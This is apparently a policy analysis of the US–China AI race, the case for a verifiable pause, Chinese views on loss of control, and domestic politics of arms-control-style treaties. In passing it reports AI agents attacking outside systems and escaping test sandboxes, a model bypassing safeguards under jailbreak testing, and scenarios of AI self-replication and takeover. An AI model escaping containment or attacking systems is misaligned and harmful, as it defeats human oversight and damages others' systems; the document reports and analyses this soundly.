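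Trump made both objections to CBS. He said racing China "makes it worth the risk" but added that the risk is "not nearly as real" as people say, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). A leader who thinks the danger is small is in the low-risk column of the two-state illustration, so Chinese restraint alone might not change his mind. Bessent and Vance both weigh danger against speed, so better evidence of danger or of Chinese restraint might change their answer.

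Together, these statements make five claims: the US lead is large, it is decisive, a pause would end it, China would refuse to pause or would cheat, and existing powers can deal with the danger.

### How large is the lead?

Trump's estimate is at the high end of the published evidence. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), published in May, gives a lower one and also compares the output of Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, with Nvidia's. Stanford University's AI Index compared each country's best models, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). The research group Epoch AI published the most recent figure on computing capacity in November, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

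| What is compared | Date (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in AI, according to Trump | September | At least 12 months, perhaps 18 or 24 |
| Lead in model intelligence, according to Anthropic | May | At least several months |
| Best American and Chinese models, Stanford AI Index | March | American model 2.7% ahead |
| Huawei's output of computing power as a share of Nvidia's | Forecast for the year | 4%, falling to 2% in 2027 |
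| One of China's largest AI data centres as a share of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee | November | About 7% |

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, but their models are only somewhat better. Anthropic gives three reasons for the smaller gap in models: Chinese companies have talented engineers, they use loopholes in US export controls to get American chips, and they practise distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The computing figures also somewhat overstate the national gap. The figure for Huawei's output excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies obtain, and Epoch AI compared single sites rather than national totals.

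Stanford's figure, however, may understate the lead. It predates Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. The makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. No one can convert a 2.7% difference in scores into a lead in months, and a follower might need a long time to gain the last few points.

Anthropic thought in May that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. Four months later, Trump said the country already had a lead of roughly that size. The lead may have grown over the summer, but Americans worry about Chinese models that are nearly as powerful and much cheaper, according to Bloomberg's report on Bessent's warning, carried by The Straits Times. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make the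 lead look fragile, since it competes with the companies it wants Washington to restrict. The American lead in models seems most likely to be between several months and a year, and an advantage in chips could widen it.

### Is the lead decisive, and would a pause lose it?

Bessent warns about China pulling away. That is a good reason for the United States not to fall far behind, but it doesn't show that the country needs to be a year ahead rather than six months.

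Anthropic argues more convincingly that even a modest lead matters. An army could put a new AI capability into use within weeks. Advanced models could speed up research on chips and biotechnology, which would widen the lead in those fields. A company with more computing power can also run more experiments, find better algorithms and build models that help design their successors. A small advantage could therefore compound until the follower could not catch up.

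However, the same paper predicts a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. In that contest, a country could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, has set out eight scenarios for the competition. His interviewer on PBS noted that in one of them, a country that falls behind can catch up without great difficulty.

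If rivals can catch up easily, a lead in AI will not last, and the leader would lose little by pausing. Trump's slogan about winning AI may be right if a lead grows over time. But it would grow because AI builds better AI, which is also the process most likely to escape human control, so racing is most dangerous when the case for winning is strongest.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium on 13 September because "China will overlap us". He is probably right about a long pause by the United States alone, because the US lead is a year or less. If both countries observed a pause, China would stop too, and the gap would stay about the same.

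If the administration's complaints about copying are accurate, even a unilateral pause would slow China somewhat, as in Gan's scenario. Bessent told the House committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models", and said "distill" was a polite word for stealing. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026), a scholar of international relations and technology also argues that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI. This effect does not justify a long unilateral pause, because China would still catch up eventually.

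### Would China decline or cheat?

Emily Feng, a White House correspondent, explained in NPR's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026) that the president's advisers fear China would promise restraint, break the promise and use the time to overtake the United States. Bessent said instead that China would not agree at all. A refusal would do the United States little harm because it would come before any American pause, but cheating is a more serious problem because the United States would already have stopped.

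Nobody has tested Bessent's prediction in public. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, noted that his words could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change the American position or that nothing would. It urged American negotiators to ask China directly whether it would consider ways of pacing AI. The September summit instead produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for talks in November, and Trump ruled out slowing down before those talks began. In a November speech, Bessent described a dialogue about testing models before release and communicating about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Feng doubted that China has any interest in building a model that could destroy humanity. If he is right, China is less certain to refuse than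 Bessent suggests.

The fear that China would cheat is better founded. On the day of Bessent's first remarks, three US security agencies said Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models, potentially with their government's knowledge. After that, Washington could reasonably demand strict inspections. But China would want to inspect American data centres in return, and Trump has said that he is "not looking to open it up". If the United States admits no inspectors, China is unlikely to admit any either, which would leave the fear of cheating unresolved. China's shortage of chips would limit what it could achieve by cheating, at least for a while, though Washington could not be sure how many chips China had hidden.

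### What Washington accepted instead

Trump's claim that existing powers are enough has some support. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House had to use export control law because the country has no safety law specific to AI. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of another model, GPT-5.6. An executive order that month made government review of new models voluntary, but the Center for American Progress says the result is effectively a secret licensing system. This system exempts Chinese models that anyone can download, so in this respect Washington restricts American developers more than Chinese ones.

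These measures show that the government can delay a product, but they do much less about loss of control inside a company. The OpenAI models that attacked outside computers in July did so during an internal test, so a ban on releasing them would have made no difference. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump also told CBS that the Justice Department manages the risk and had warned the head of a large AI company to get ready for prison. That threat may deter an executive from recklessness, but it doesn't give engineers a way to control a system they do not understand, and it doesn't apply to developers in China.

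On 29 September the administration added a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page text. Each company is to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they act as intended, during training as well as in use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
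3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord addresses loss of control by asking companies to make sure that their models do not break into other systems in unintended ways, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also covers training, which the June restrictions did not. But it sets no limit on capabilities or speed. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding", while Johnson called it a statement of principles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

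The White House announced deadlines later, saying on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. As of 6 December, it is too early to know whether the companies will meet these deadlines or how demanding the standards will be. The accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

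The administration took two leading models off the market and asked for auditors, which suggests that it is concerned about AI. The June ban also shows that it is willing to bind companies. But it has avoided any commitment that would bind the government itself, or that another country could hold it to. Even its agreement with Xi that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI did not appear in any written statement after their November talks, according to VOA. Measures like the ban let the administration act on its concern while remaining free to change its mind, so rivals cannot treat them as a promise.

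### Keeping the lead, or spending some of it

Anthropic makes a serious safety argument for staying ahead. When two countries are level, companies in both will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to impose rules that might let the other country pull ahead. A country with a comfortable lead has room to be careful. It also matters which country leads. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic adds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

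But a lead makes AI safer only if somebody uses it to slow down, and Trump has ruled that out. A national lead also doesn't give American companies time to spare, because their closest competitors are mostly each other. If Anthropic is a month behind OpenAI, OpenAI can't relax just because China is a year behind. For companies to use a lead over China to be more cautious, Washington would have to restrain competition among them, by setting common rules or letting them coordinate. Amodei wants the lead for this purpose. The administration also wants to stay ahead but has not accepted his proposal to slow down.

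A leader also has the least to lose from a short pause that both sides agree to. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead, both countries agree to stop for three months, and China secretly carries on at its usual speed. The American lead falls to nine months. If the true lead is only four months, it falls to one, which is far more worrying. So if Trump is right that the lead is large, he has less reason to refuse a three-month pause. If China kept its word, the United States would keep its whole lead and gain three months for safety research on the most advanced models, where the danger is greatest.

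The administration could answer that if a lead builds on itself, even a pause that everyone honored would deprive the United States of three months in which its advantage would have grown. It might also find a pause hard to end. These drawbacks are real, but they look modest for a short pause with a fixed end date, and the forecast for chips suggests that a few months would not help China close the gap in computing power.

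The leader also has the most to offer. China wants advanced chips, and Washington already allows some sales, including Nvidia's H200 under licence, and could make further sales depend on restraint. It could also share what it knows about the danger. The Center for American Progress recommends that negotiators begin with a technical briefing on the July attack and let Chinese officials ask questions. It also wants both countries to publish their research on controlling AI, and argues that the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people download around the world. Washington could make such an offer without stopping first or trusting Beijing, and China's response would be better evidence of its intentions than Bessent's prediction.

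## Why has China not backed a pause although it calls for human control of AI?

President Xi Jinping has spoken more plainly than Donald Trump about losing control of AI, but he has not proposed slowing its development. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also urged governments to keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". Most of the speech was about growth and sharing. Xi praised open-source AI, promised to help poorer countries, and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop both fast and steadily.

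At the White House on 24 September, Xi again raised human control of AI, saying that China and the United States had both the ability and the responsibility to maintain it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*. Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. Xi's reported remarks neither confirm nor contradict Trump's claim about China's position.

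Two Chinese diplomats have used language closer to a call for a pause. After the summit, Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). In 2023 Zhang Jun, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to press a stop button at critical moments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Both men wanted the means to stop, much as the *Pacing the Frontier* letter did, but neither called for a pause.

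Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the most detailed official account of the dangers on 13 September, in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. He put political security first among six risks, warning that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The others were cyberattacks (where he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber), espionage, foreign technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and war. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) reports that his remedies included a national platform for monitoring AI risks, faster legislation and more research into Chinese chips and software. His response to AI risk therefore includes improving China's ability to develop AI.

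None of these officials endorsed a limit on training, a ceiling on capabilities or a halt, either by China alone or jointly with the United States. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, says Beijing rejected the American calls. Chen's article is weak evidence for that. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that the article did not mention those calls, but it came out one day after Amodei's essay, and Chen had presumably finished writing it before the essay appeared. The Foreign Ministry did respond to Amodei, complaining of "threat narratives", and the party-run Global Times called his plan to contain China a delusion, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. They were rejecting a plan to keep China behind, not an offer to stop together.

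### What "loss of control" means in Chinese documents

Chinese regulators have written about AI escaping human control since 2024, but they have used the phrase for very different problems. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the phrase through the first two versions of a national safety framework, and The Standard's version of the same report covers the rules for AI agents. The latest framework is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

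| Date | Document | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Safety framework, first version | A future AI obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control |
| September 2025 | Safety framework, second version | The same, after a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | An agent behaves improperly and its developer cannot detect it, block it or recover from it |
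| September 2026 | Safety framework, third version | AI improves itself at a speed, or in a direction, that people can no longer predict or control |

The last row describes recursive self-improvement, one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. The committee responds that the trend deserves attention and vigilance. A page later, it makes promoting AI innovation and development the first priority, with preventing risk as the aim of governance. Martin points out that the framework is guidance and not law.

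The rules for agents are more practical. Developers must improve their ability to intervene when an agent misbehaves, and users should keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters would be the world's first. China addresses AI takeover mostly in guidance, while its more concrete rules deal with failures that engineers can already observe. That is a reasonable way to regulate products, but it does not cover the case where a developer should not train the next model at all.

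Chen's main worry was instead that people would use AI against the Communist Party, which could happen even if every model did exactly what its user wanted. A censor and a safety researcher can both ask for AI to stay under control but disagree about what that requires. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab on the many Chinese definitions of the phrase and warns that either government could use such disagreements to avoid a deal. Xi and an American president could easily sign a statement on human control, but a pause would need something more exact, such as a test result at which both countries stop.

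### What China would give up

A country that is behind in AI can object that a pause might keep it behind. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of pause. If each country froze at its current level, the agreement would preserve the American lead. A common ceiling well below both countries' current models, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would limit future American and Chinese training runs to the same size. American companies would still have better existing models and more chips to run them, and could restart faster when the pause ended. A ceiling would nevertheless be much better for China than a freeze.

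According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese observers also think Washington asks for guardrails when the American lead in a technology is small and relies on pressure when the lead is overwhelming. On this view, a request for a pause is a sign that China is catching up and should continue. The theory is hard to disprove, though, because both American friendliness and American pressure would count as evidence of the same intention.

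Beijing would find inspection harder to accept than the limit itself. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an on-site American inspector would have to approve medium-sized Chinese training runs. Chen's ministry catches foreign spies, and his article warned that foreign intelligence agencies were already using AI to collect Chinese data. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, expects that China will never give up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). "Never" may be too strong, but China would probably accept chip counts long before it let foreigners read training code.

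AI is also part of China's plans for economic growth. Xi told the Shanghai conference that the core industries of the "smart economy" were worth at least a trillion yuan, and that China had advanced its AI Plus Initiative in recent years. The initiative is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government (Cowhig, 2026). More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June.

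This is a weaker reason to refuse a pause than it first appears, because most of the programme is about using AI, and factories and hospitals could keep using existing models while companies stopped training bigger ones. A pause would do more damage to the parts that depend on frontier progress, such as automated research. In the passage Cowhig translates, Chen describes innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement, so an official who proposed giving up a year of innovation would be arguing against that order of priorities.

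Open-weight models give China another reason to be cautious about a pause. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, lets anyone download, run and alter the model. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 during the Shanghai conference and said that, with 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model in the world. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, report that Chinese open models appeal to developing countries, often because they cost less than American ones. Scher and colleagues also want to limit further training of existing models. Beijing would find it almost impossible to enforce that limit on copies abroad, because developers cannot recall models they have published. A strict pause would therefore probably require China to stop publishing its strongest models.

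There are good safety arguments for and against releasing open models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to analyse the attack because more restricted American models had been less useful. But in August, Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. According to the Center for American Progress, some experts took Xi's remarks on control as a hint that he might restrict open models if they caused security problems.

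### What China would gain if America stopped

The same weak position gives China reasons to want a pause. A joint halt would prevent the United States from turning its advantage in chips into a much larger lead in models. Chinese officials already worry that someone could use Mythos as a weapon against their country and question why Anthropic denies China access for ordinary purposes, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

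A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could also threaten party rule, which the leadership has gone to great lengths to protect, according to the Center for American Progress. The center thinks Beijing is confident in its control over Chinese developers and sees more danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. If so, China has a selfish reason to want American caution and could act on it without goodwill or trust.

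Chen's article supports only part of this argument. He named American models, but he described what attackers could do with them, not what the models might do by themselves. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, came closer to the full argument on 1 September, when she or her office singled out frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done.

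Beijing's trust in its own developers may also be misplaced, given Kimi K3's behavior in the British test. In May, Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Chinese models to soon pose risks comparable to those of the leading American models.

Almost all these gains depend on the United States stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most advanced system creates the danger, so a pause by a country that is well behind hardly reduces the risk. China therefore has good reason to welcome an American pause, some reason to accept a joint one, and very little reason to pause first.

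China could still call for a joint pause. Doing so would embarrass Trump and do China little harm. It may have stayed silent because the call would weaken its other arguments. If frontier AI is dangerous enough to stop, American limits on chip sales to China look more reasonable, and the US could respond by asking to inspect Chinese data centres. This is a guess based on China's interests, and it would explain why Chinese officials readily discuss human control of AI but rarely mention the speed of its development.

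### Two conditions from a state broadcaster

Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, posted China's terms on 30 August, before the September talks. The post attacked Anthropic but also set two conditions for serious discussions. The parties must jointly separate genuine security threats from "mere technological competition", and the United States must show that its rules also bind its own companies.

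The first condition is easy to apply in extreme cases. Help with making a biological weapon is a security threat, and a cheaper chatbot is competition. But many frontier capabilities are both. A model that finds software flaws can help a company repair its browser or help an army break into a power grid. Automated AI research is even harder to classify, because it may be the largest source of both commercial advantage and danger. The two governments could probably agree on a short list of forbidden uses, but a pause has to restrict some competition too. Deciding jointly what counts as a threat would also give each government a veto over the definition.

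The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. It finds the post's mention of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm more promising. If both countries ran the same tests, they might eventually agree on a result that would require them to stop. The post gives no details, so the Center proposes a working group to find out what the Chinese side has in mind.

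The post's second condition was that Washington investigate companies such as Anthropic, make them publish the rules of their "identification mechanisms", and submit these to outside audits. This was partly a complaint about privacy, since the post accused Claude of covert monitoring. The Center thinks the United States has already mostly met the condition, citing the restrictions on releasing American models, investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general, and an Illinois law that requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

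That seems generous, because the federal framework for reviewing models is secret and the September accord is voluntary, so Beijing cannot check whether either has much effect. Washington could largely meet the condition by publishing the framework, without giving China access to any model. It could fairly ask for something in return, because the government reviews that Chinese models must pass before release do not cover later changes, as Hajdari reports.

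A post like this carries some authority, but much less than a statement by Xi or the Foreign Ministry. Officials often use the account to signal their thinking, according to Bloomberg, but they can disown a post more easily than a speech. Two earlier statements make the post more credible. Xi had already objected in July to stretching the idea of national security, which is close to the first condition. People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, had attached conditions to the talks on 1 June, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026).

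The two governments met despite the conditions. Xie said they held their first AI dialogue around the time of Xi's visit, and the Foreign Ministry said afterwards that China was willing to keep communicating, according to CGTN's *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI* (2026). The post therefore looks like an opening position in a negotiation, and probably an approved one.

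### Chinese experts disagree about the danger and the motive

Some prominent Chinese scientists are as worried as their Western colleagues. Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, has warned of existential risks and said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Yi Zeng, another of its leaders, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. He also signed that year's open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. In April 2026 he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. These statements show that a well-placed Chinese scientist can support a pause in public, but not how common such views are, because MIRI, which favours a halt, chose them for being encouraging.

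Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing take the danger seriously but ask for less than a pause. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026), Xiao Qian writes that some risks are too large for any country to manage alone. She is particularly concerned that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. She wants more expert talks, channels for reporting incidents and joint discussion of safety tests. Sun Chenghao lists loss of control among the risks that China and the United States share, but thinks distrust and the difficulty of verification will limit cooperation for now. He would begin with less sensitive subjects and build on the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden that humans must control nuclear weapons.

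Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai doubt the motives behind the American proposals. Their paper *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) examines Anthropic's 4 June call for a verifiable way to pause. Three days earlier, the company had filed confidentially to go public, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the call, it released two more advanced models. The researchers suggest that warnings about powerful AI also advertise the company that builds it. They add that Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter, when his company had less to protect.

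These facts are a fair reason to examine Anthropic's proposal closely, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary, since a company can profit from a true warning. The Fudan researchers have a stronger point about military work. They cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They also note that eight other technology companies have agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. A Chinese negotiator would want to know whether a pause covered such projects and who could check, and a promise by companies alone would not answer either question.

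The Fudan researchers conclude that "No state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities" and that a pause agreed among companies would become a tool of rivalry between states. Their objection applies less to a treaty that binds both governments. Tse, who talks to experts in both countries, thinks they largely agree about the risks and differ in how they frame and rank them.

### Why Beijing prefers a larger room

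Beijing wants a broad group of countries to set the rules for AI, with the United Nations in the main role. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said on 15 September, when reporters asked about the American warnings, that no country or company can find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

In July China also founded its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The United States, Britain and the European Union did not join. Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and political groupings, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng and Chan interviewed,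 sees the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

China has more influence in a forum like the one in Shanghai than it would have in negotiating a restriction with Washington. The United States is stronger and would probably choose the subject and set the first terms of a bilateral deal. In Shanghai, China has more AI to offer than any other member, and most of the others want access to the technology more than limits on it. Xi can also present China as a provider of AI to poorer countries, whereas a joint pause would make it one of two powers withholding the technology. Sun insists that cooperation with the United States must not become a "G2" in which the two countries decide for everyone else.

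The broad forum is a weak way to control frontier AI because the leading developer's government is absent and the members other than China do little frontier work. United Nations rules that depend on consensus would be slow, and any country could delay a limit it disliked. A government that wanted to avoid restrictions could therefore sincerely support this process and still expect none for years.

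But China has dealt with Washington directly. It accepted the incident channel and the regular dialogue, and it made the nuclear weapons agreement with Biden. None of these arrangements limited its development of AI. So far, it has talked with the United States about dangers but looked to a wider group for rules.

### How much public texts reveal

Outsiders must rely mostly on statements that Chinese officials made to particular audiences. Xi was speaking to developing countries in Shanghai and to Trump in Washington. Chen was writing for Chinese officials, so his article is probably better evidence of what the security services worry about. But a security minister is likely to emphasise spies and hostile propaganda, and he does not speak for everyone who advises Xi.

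Chinese regulators clearly know about the risk of AI escaping control, since they have described it in three successive frameworks and added recursive self-improvement to the latest. Chinese leaders' plans, budgets and speeches all show that they also want AI development to continue. None of these texts shows whether Xi privately thinks a catastrophe is likely. He could have given the same Shanghai speech if he only wanted to look responsible.

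It is even harder to tell what China would do if the United States offered to stop. Its statements are consistent with a government that would refuse any limit, or one that would accept a fair limit but sees no point in asking Trump for it. A sacrifice made for safety would be better evidence than another speech. If Beijing stopped a Chinese company from publishing a powerful open model because people might lose control of it, it would give up influence abroad, and Washington would have reason to take notice.

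## What does it cost a leader at home to seem to give up power?

Trump and Xi would still need support at home for any deal they reached. In the United States, voters, senators, companies and investors can all punish a president for a pause they dislike. In China, senior members of the Communist Party matter most. Any of these groups may see a pause as giving power to a rival, even if it makes their country safer.

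A leader can lose support at home just for seeming to give up power, which is a reason not to sign a pause. Breaking that promise later also brings an audience cost, which is the support a leader loses for going back on a public commitment.

### Going back on a public commitment

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis between two states as a test of endurance. At each moment a leader can attack, escalate or back down, and backing down does the leader more political harm at home the longer the public confrontation has lasted. A leader who carries on despite this growing risk shows the other side that they are serious. In the model, the balance of military power has no direct effect once the crisis has begun, and the side whose leader would suffer more at home for backing down is always less likely to do so. Fearon thought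 this would make democracies more believable than dictatorships.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to find the first direct evidence of audience costs. They appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew as a crisis escalated. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that audiences punish leaders both for breaking their word and for threatening force in the first place. A pause might divide people in a similar way, with some punishing a president for breaking it and others for ever agreeing to it.

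Most research on audience costs concerns threats, whereas a pause is a promise of restraint. A closer parallel is a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether voters punish that. Voters would probably forgive a president who ended a pause because China had cheated, and some would demand that the president end it. So audience costs would mainly discourage a president from ending a pause without a good excuse.

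Trump has already promised the opposite, at the United Nations and after the September summit, so a reversal would be more embarrassing. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, point out that earlier research consistently found that people of both parties disapprove of leaders who damage the country's reputation for resolve. They also recall Trump's boast that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters. If his supporters are that loyal, he can change his mind without losing many of them, but Beijing would then have less reason to believe he would keep his word.

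### Why a hawk can sign what would sink a dove

Political scientists call a leader who favours confrontation with rivals a hawk, and one who favours compromise a dove. The usual example of a hawk making peace is Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist who visited Communist China in 1972. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leaders do, so they judge a deal partly by who is offering it. They can assume a hawk's deal is worth having because hawks dislike deals, whereas a dove might have wanted one whatever the circumstances.

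Mattes and Weeks tested this reasoning with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) and found that hawks are better placed at home to start a reconciliation. In the experiment that Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe for general readers, 1,200 Americans answered questions in April and May 2017 about a fictional President Richards in 2027. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. In the scenario, relations with China were very tense, particularly in the Arctic. Half the respondents read that Richards had withdrawn troops from the region and cancelled exercises there, and the other half read that he had changed nothing.

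The friendly gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points if Richards was a dove and by 12 if he was a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both the dove and the hawk lost support, but the dove lost significantly more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained support, but respondents still penalised the dove.

Richards moved before China had offered anything, so his gesture is more like pausing first than making a joint deal. The result is discouraging for a dove considering going first, because he would lose support even if the rival did everything he hoped. The hawk also lost support, at least until China responded well. But the experiment used an invented president with no record, and withdrawing troops from the Arctic doesn't threaten people's finances as an AI pause might. The gap between hawks and doves is therefore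 probably a better guide to the politics of a pause than the exact numbers.

### What the Senate charges for a treaty

A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz use a mathematical model and four historical cases to argue that doves can win that approval but have to make more concessions to get it than hawks do.

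In the model, each politician weighs spending at home against strength abroad. If a country devotes a share m of its resources to its military and its rival devotes a share r, a politician values the result at (1 − m) + g × m/(m + r), where g is higher for hawks. Suppose the rival spends 10% of its resources and the country spends 15%. A dove with a g of 0.4 would like to spend 10%, and a hawk with a g of 0.9 would like to spend 20%. The dove wants to cut spending whether or not the rival does, while the hawk would agree to cuts only as part of a deal that the rival keeps.

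That difference gives the dove a credibility problem. The president knows whether the rival is likely to keep the treaty, but most senators do not, and they worry that a dove would sign even if the rival were likely to break it. A few specialists in the Senate also know, and if a hawk among them endorses the treaty, the other senators are reassured. That specialist can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Other senators can trust the endorsement even when the president has won it with concessions, because the specialist would demand more for supporting a dangerous treaty than a safe one. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium.

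They then compared two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow, each pair having one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | Senate result | What the president offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | New weapons, mostly ones he already wanted |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Withdrawn in 1980 | Defence budget growth of about 4% instead of 3% |
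| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | No votes against | Almost nothing |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons |

Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat who wanted the defence budget to grow by 4% to 5%. They came close to a bargain, but Carter withdrew the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Obama spent months courting Jon Kyl, a Republican who had opposed arms control for years. When Kyl withdrew his support, Obama turned to another Republican, Bob Corker, and kept the promised money in place.

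Four cases cannot isolate the effect of a president's reputation. Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia gave senators a separate reason to doubt New START, and the treaty's new inspection rules gave them more to debate. Still, the treaties in the second pair had similar terms, and the difference in price is very large.

A president would probably have to concede more at home for an AI pause than for any of these treaties. Few interest groups lobby on nuclear arms control, as Kreps and colleagues point out, whereas trade deals attract many groups that want something in return and that keep Congress informed. AI is much more like trade in that respect. Suitable concessions would also be harder to find. Obama could offer senators new nuclear weapons programmes because New START allowed them, and Moscow doesn't seem to have objected. If a president won a senator's vote with a large military AI programme,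 Beijing would have good reason to think the pause was a fraud. More money for ships or missile defence would be safer, though it might not satisfy a senator who worries specifically about AI.

Political polarisation makes Senate approval even harder to win. As the parties move apart, the senator with the deciding vote has views further from a Democratic president's, and the opposing party gains more by denying that president a victory. Only 7% of the Republican senators who voted supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, and it failed by 48 votes to 51. New START had the support of 32%. Senators can also set their conditions before negotiators finish, as they did with a vote on climate policy in 1997.

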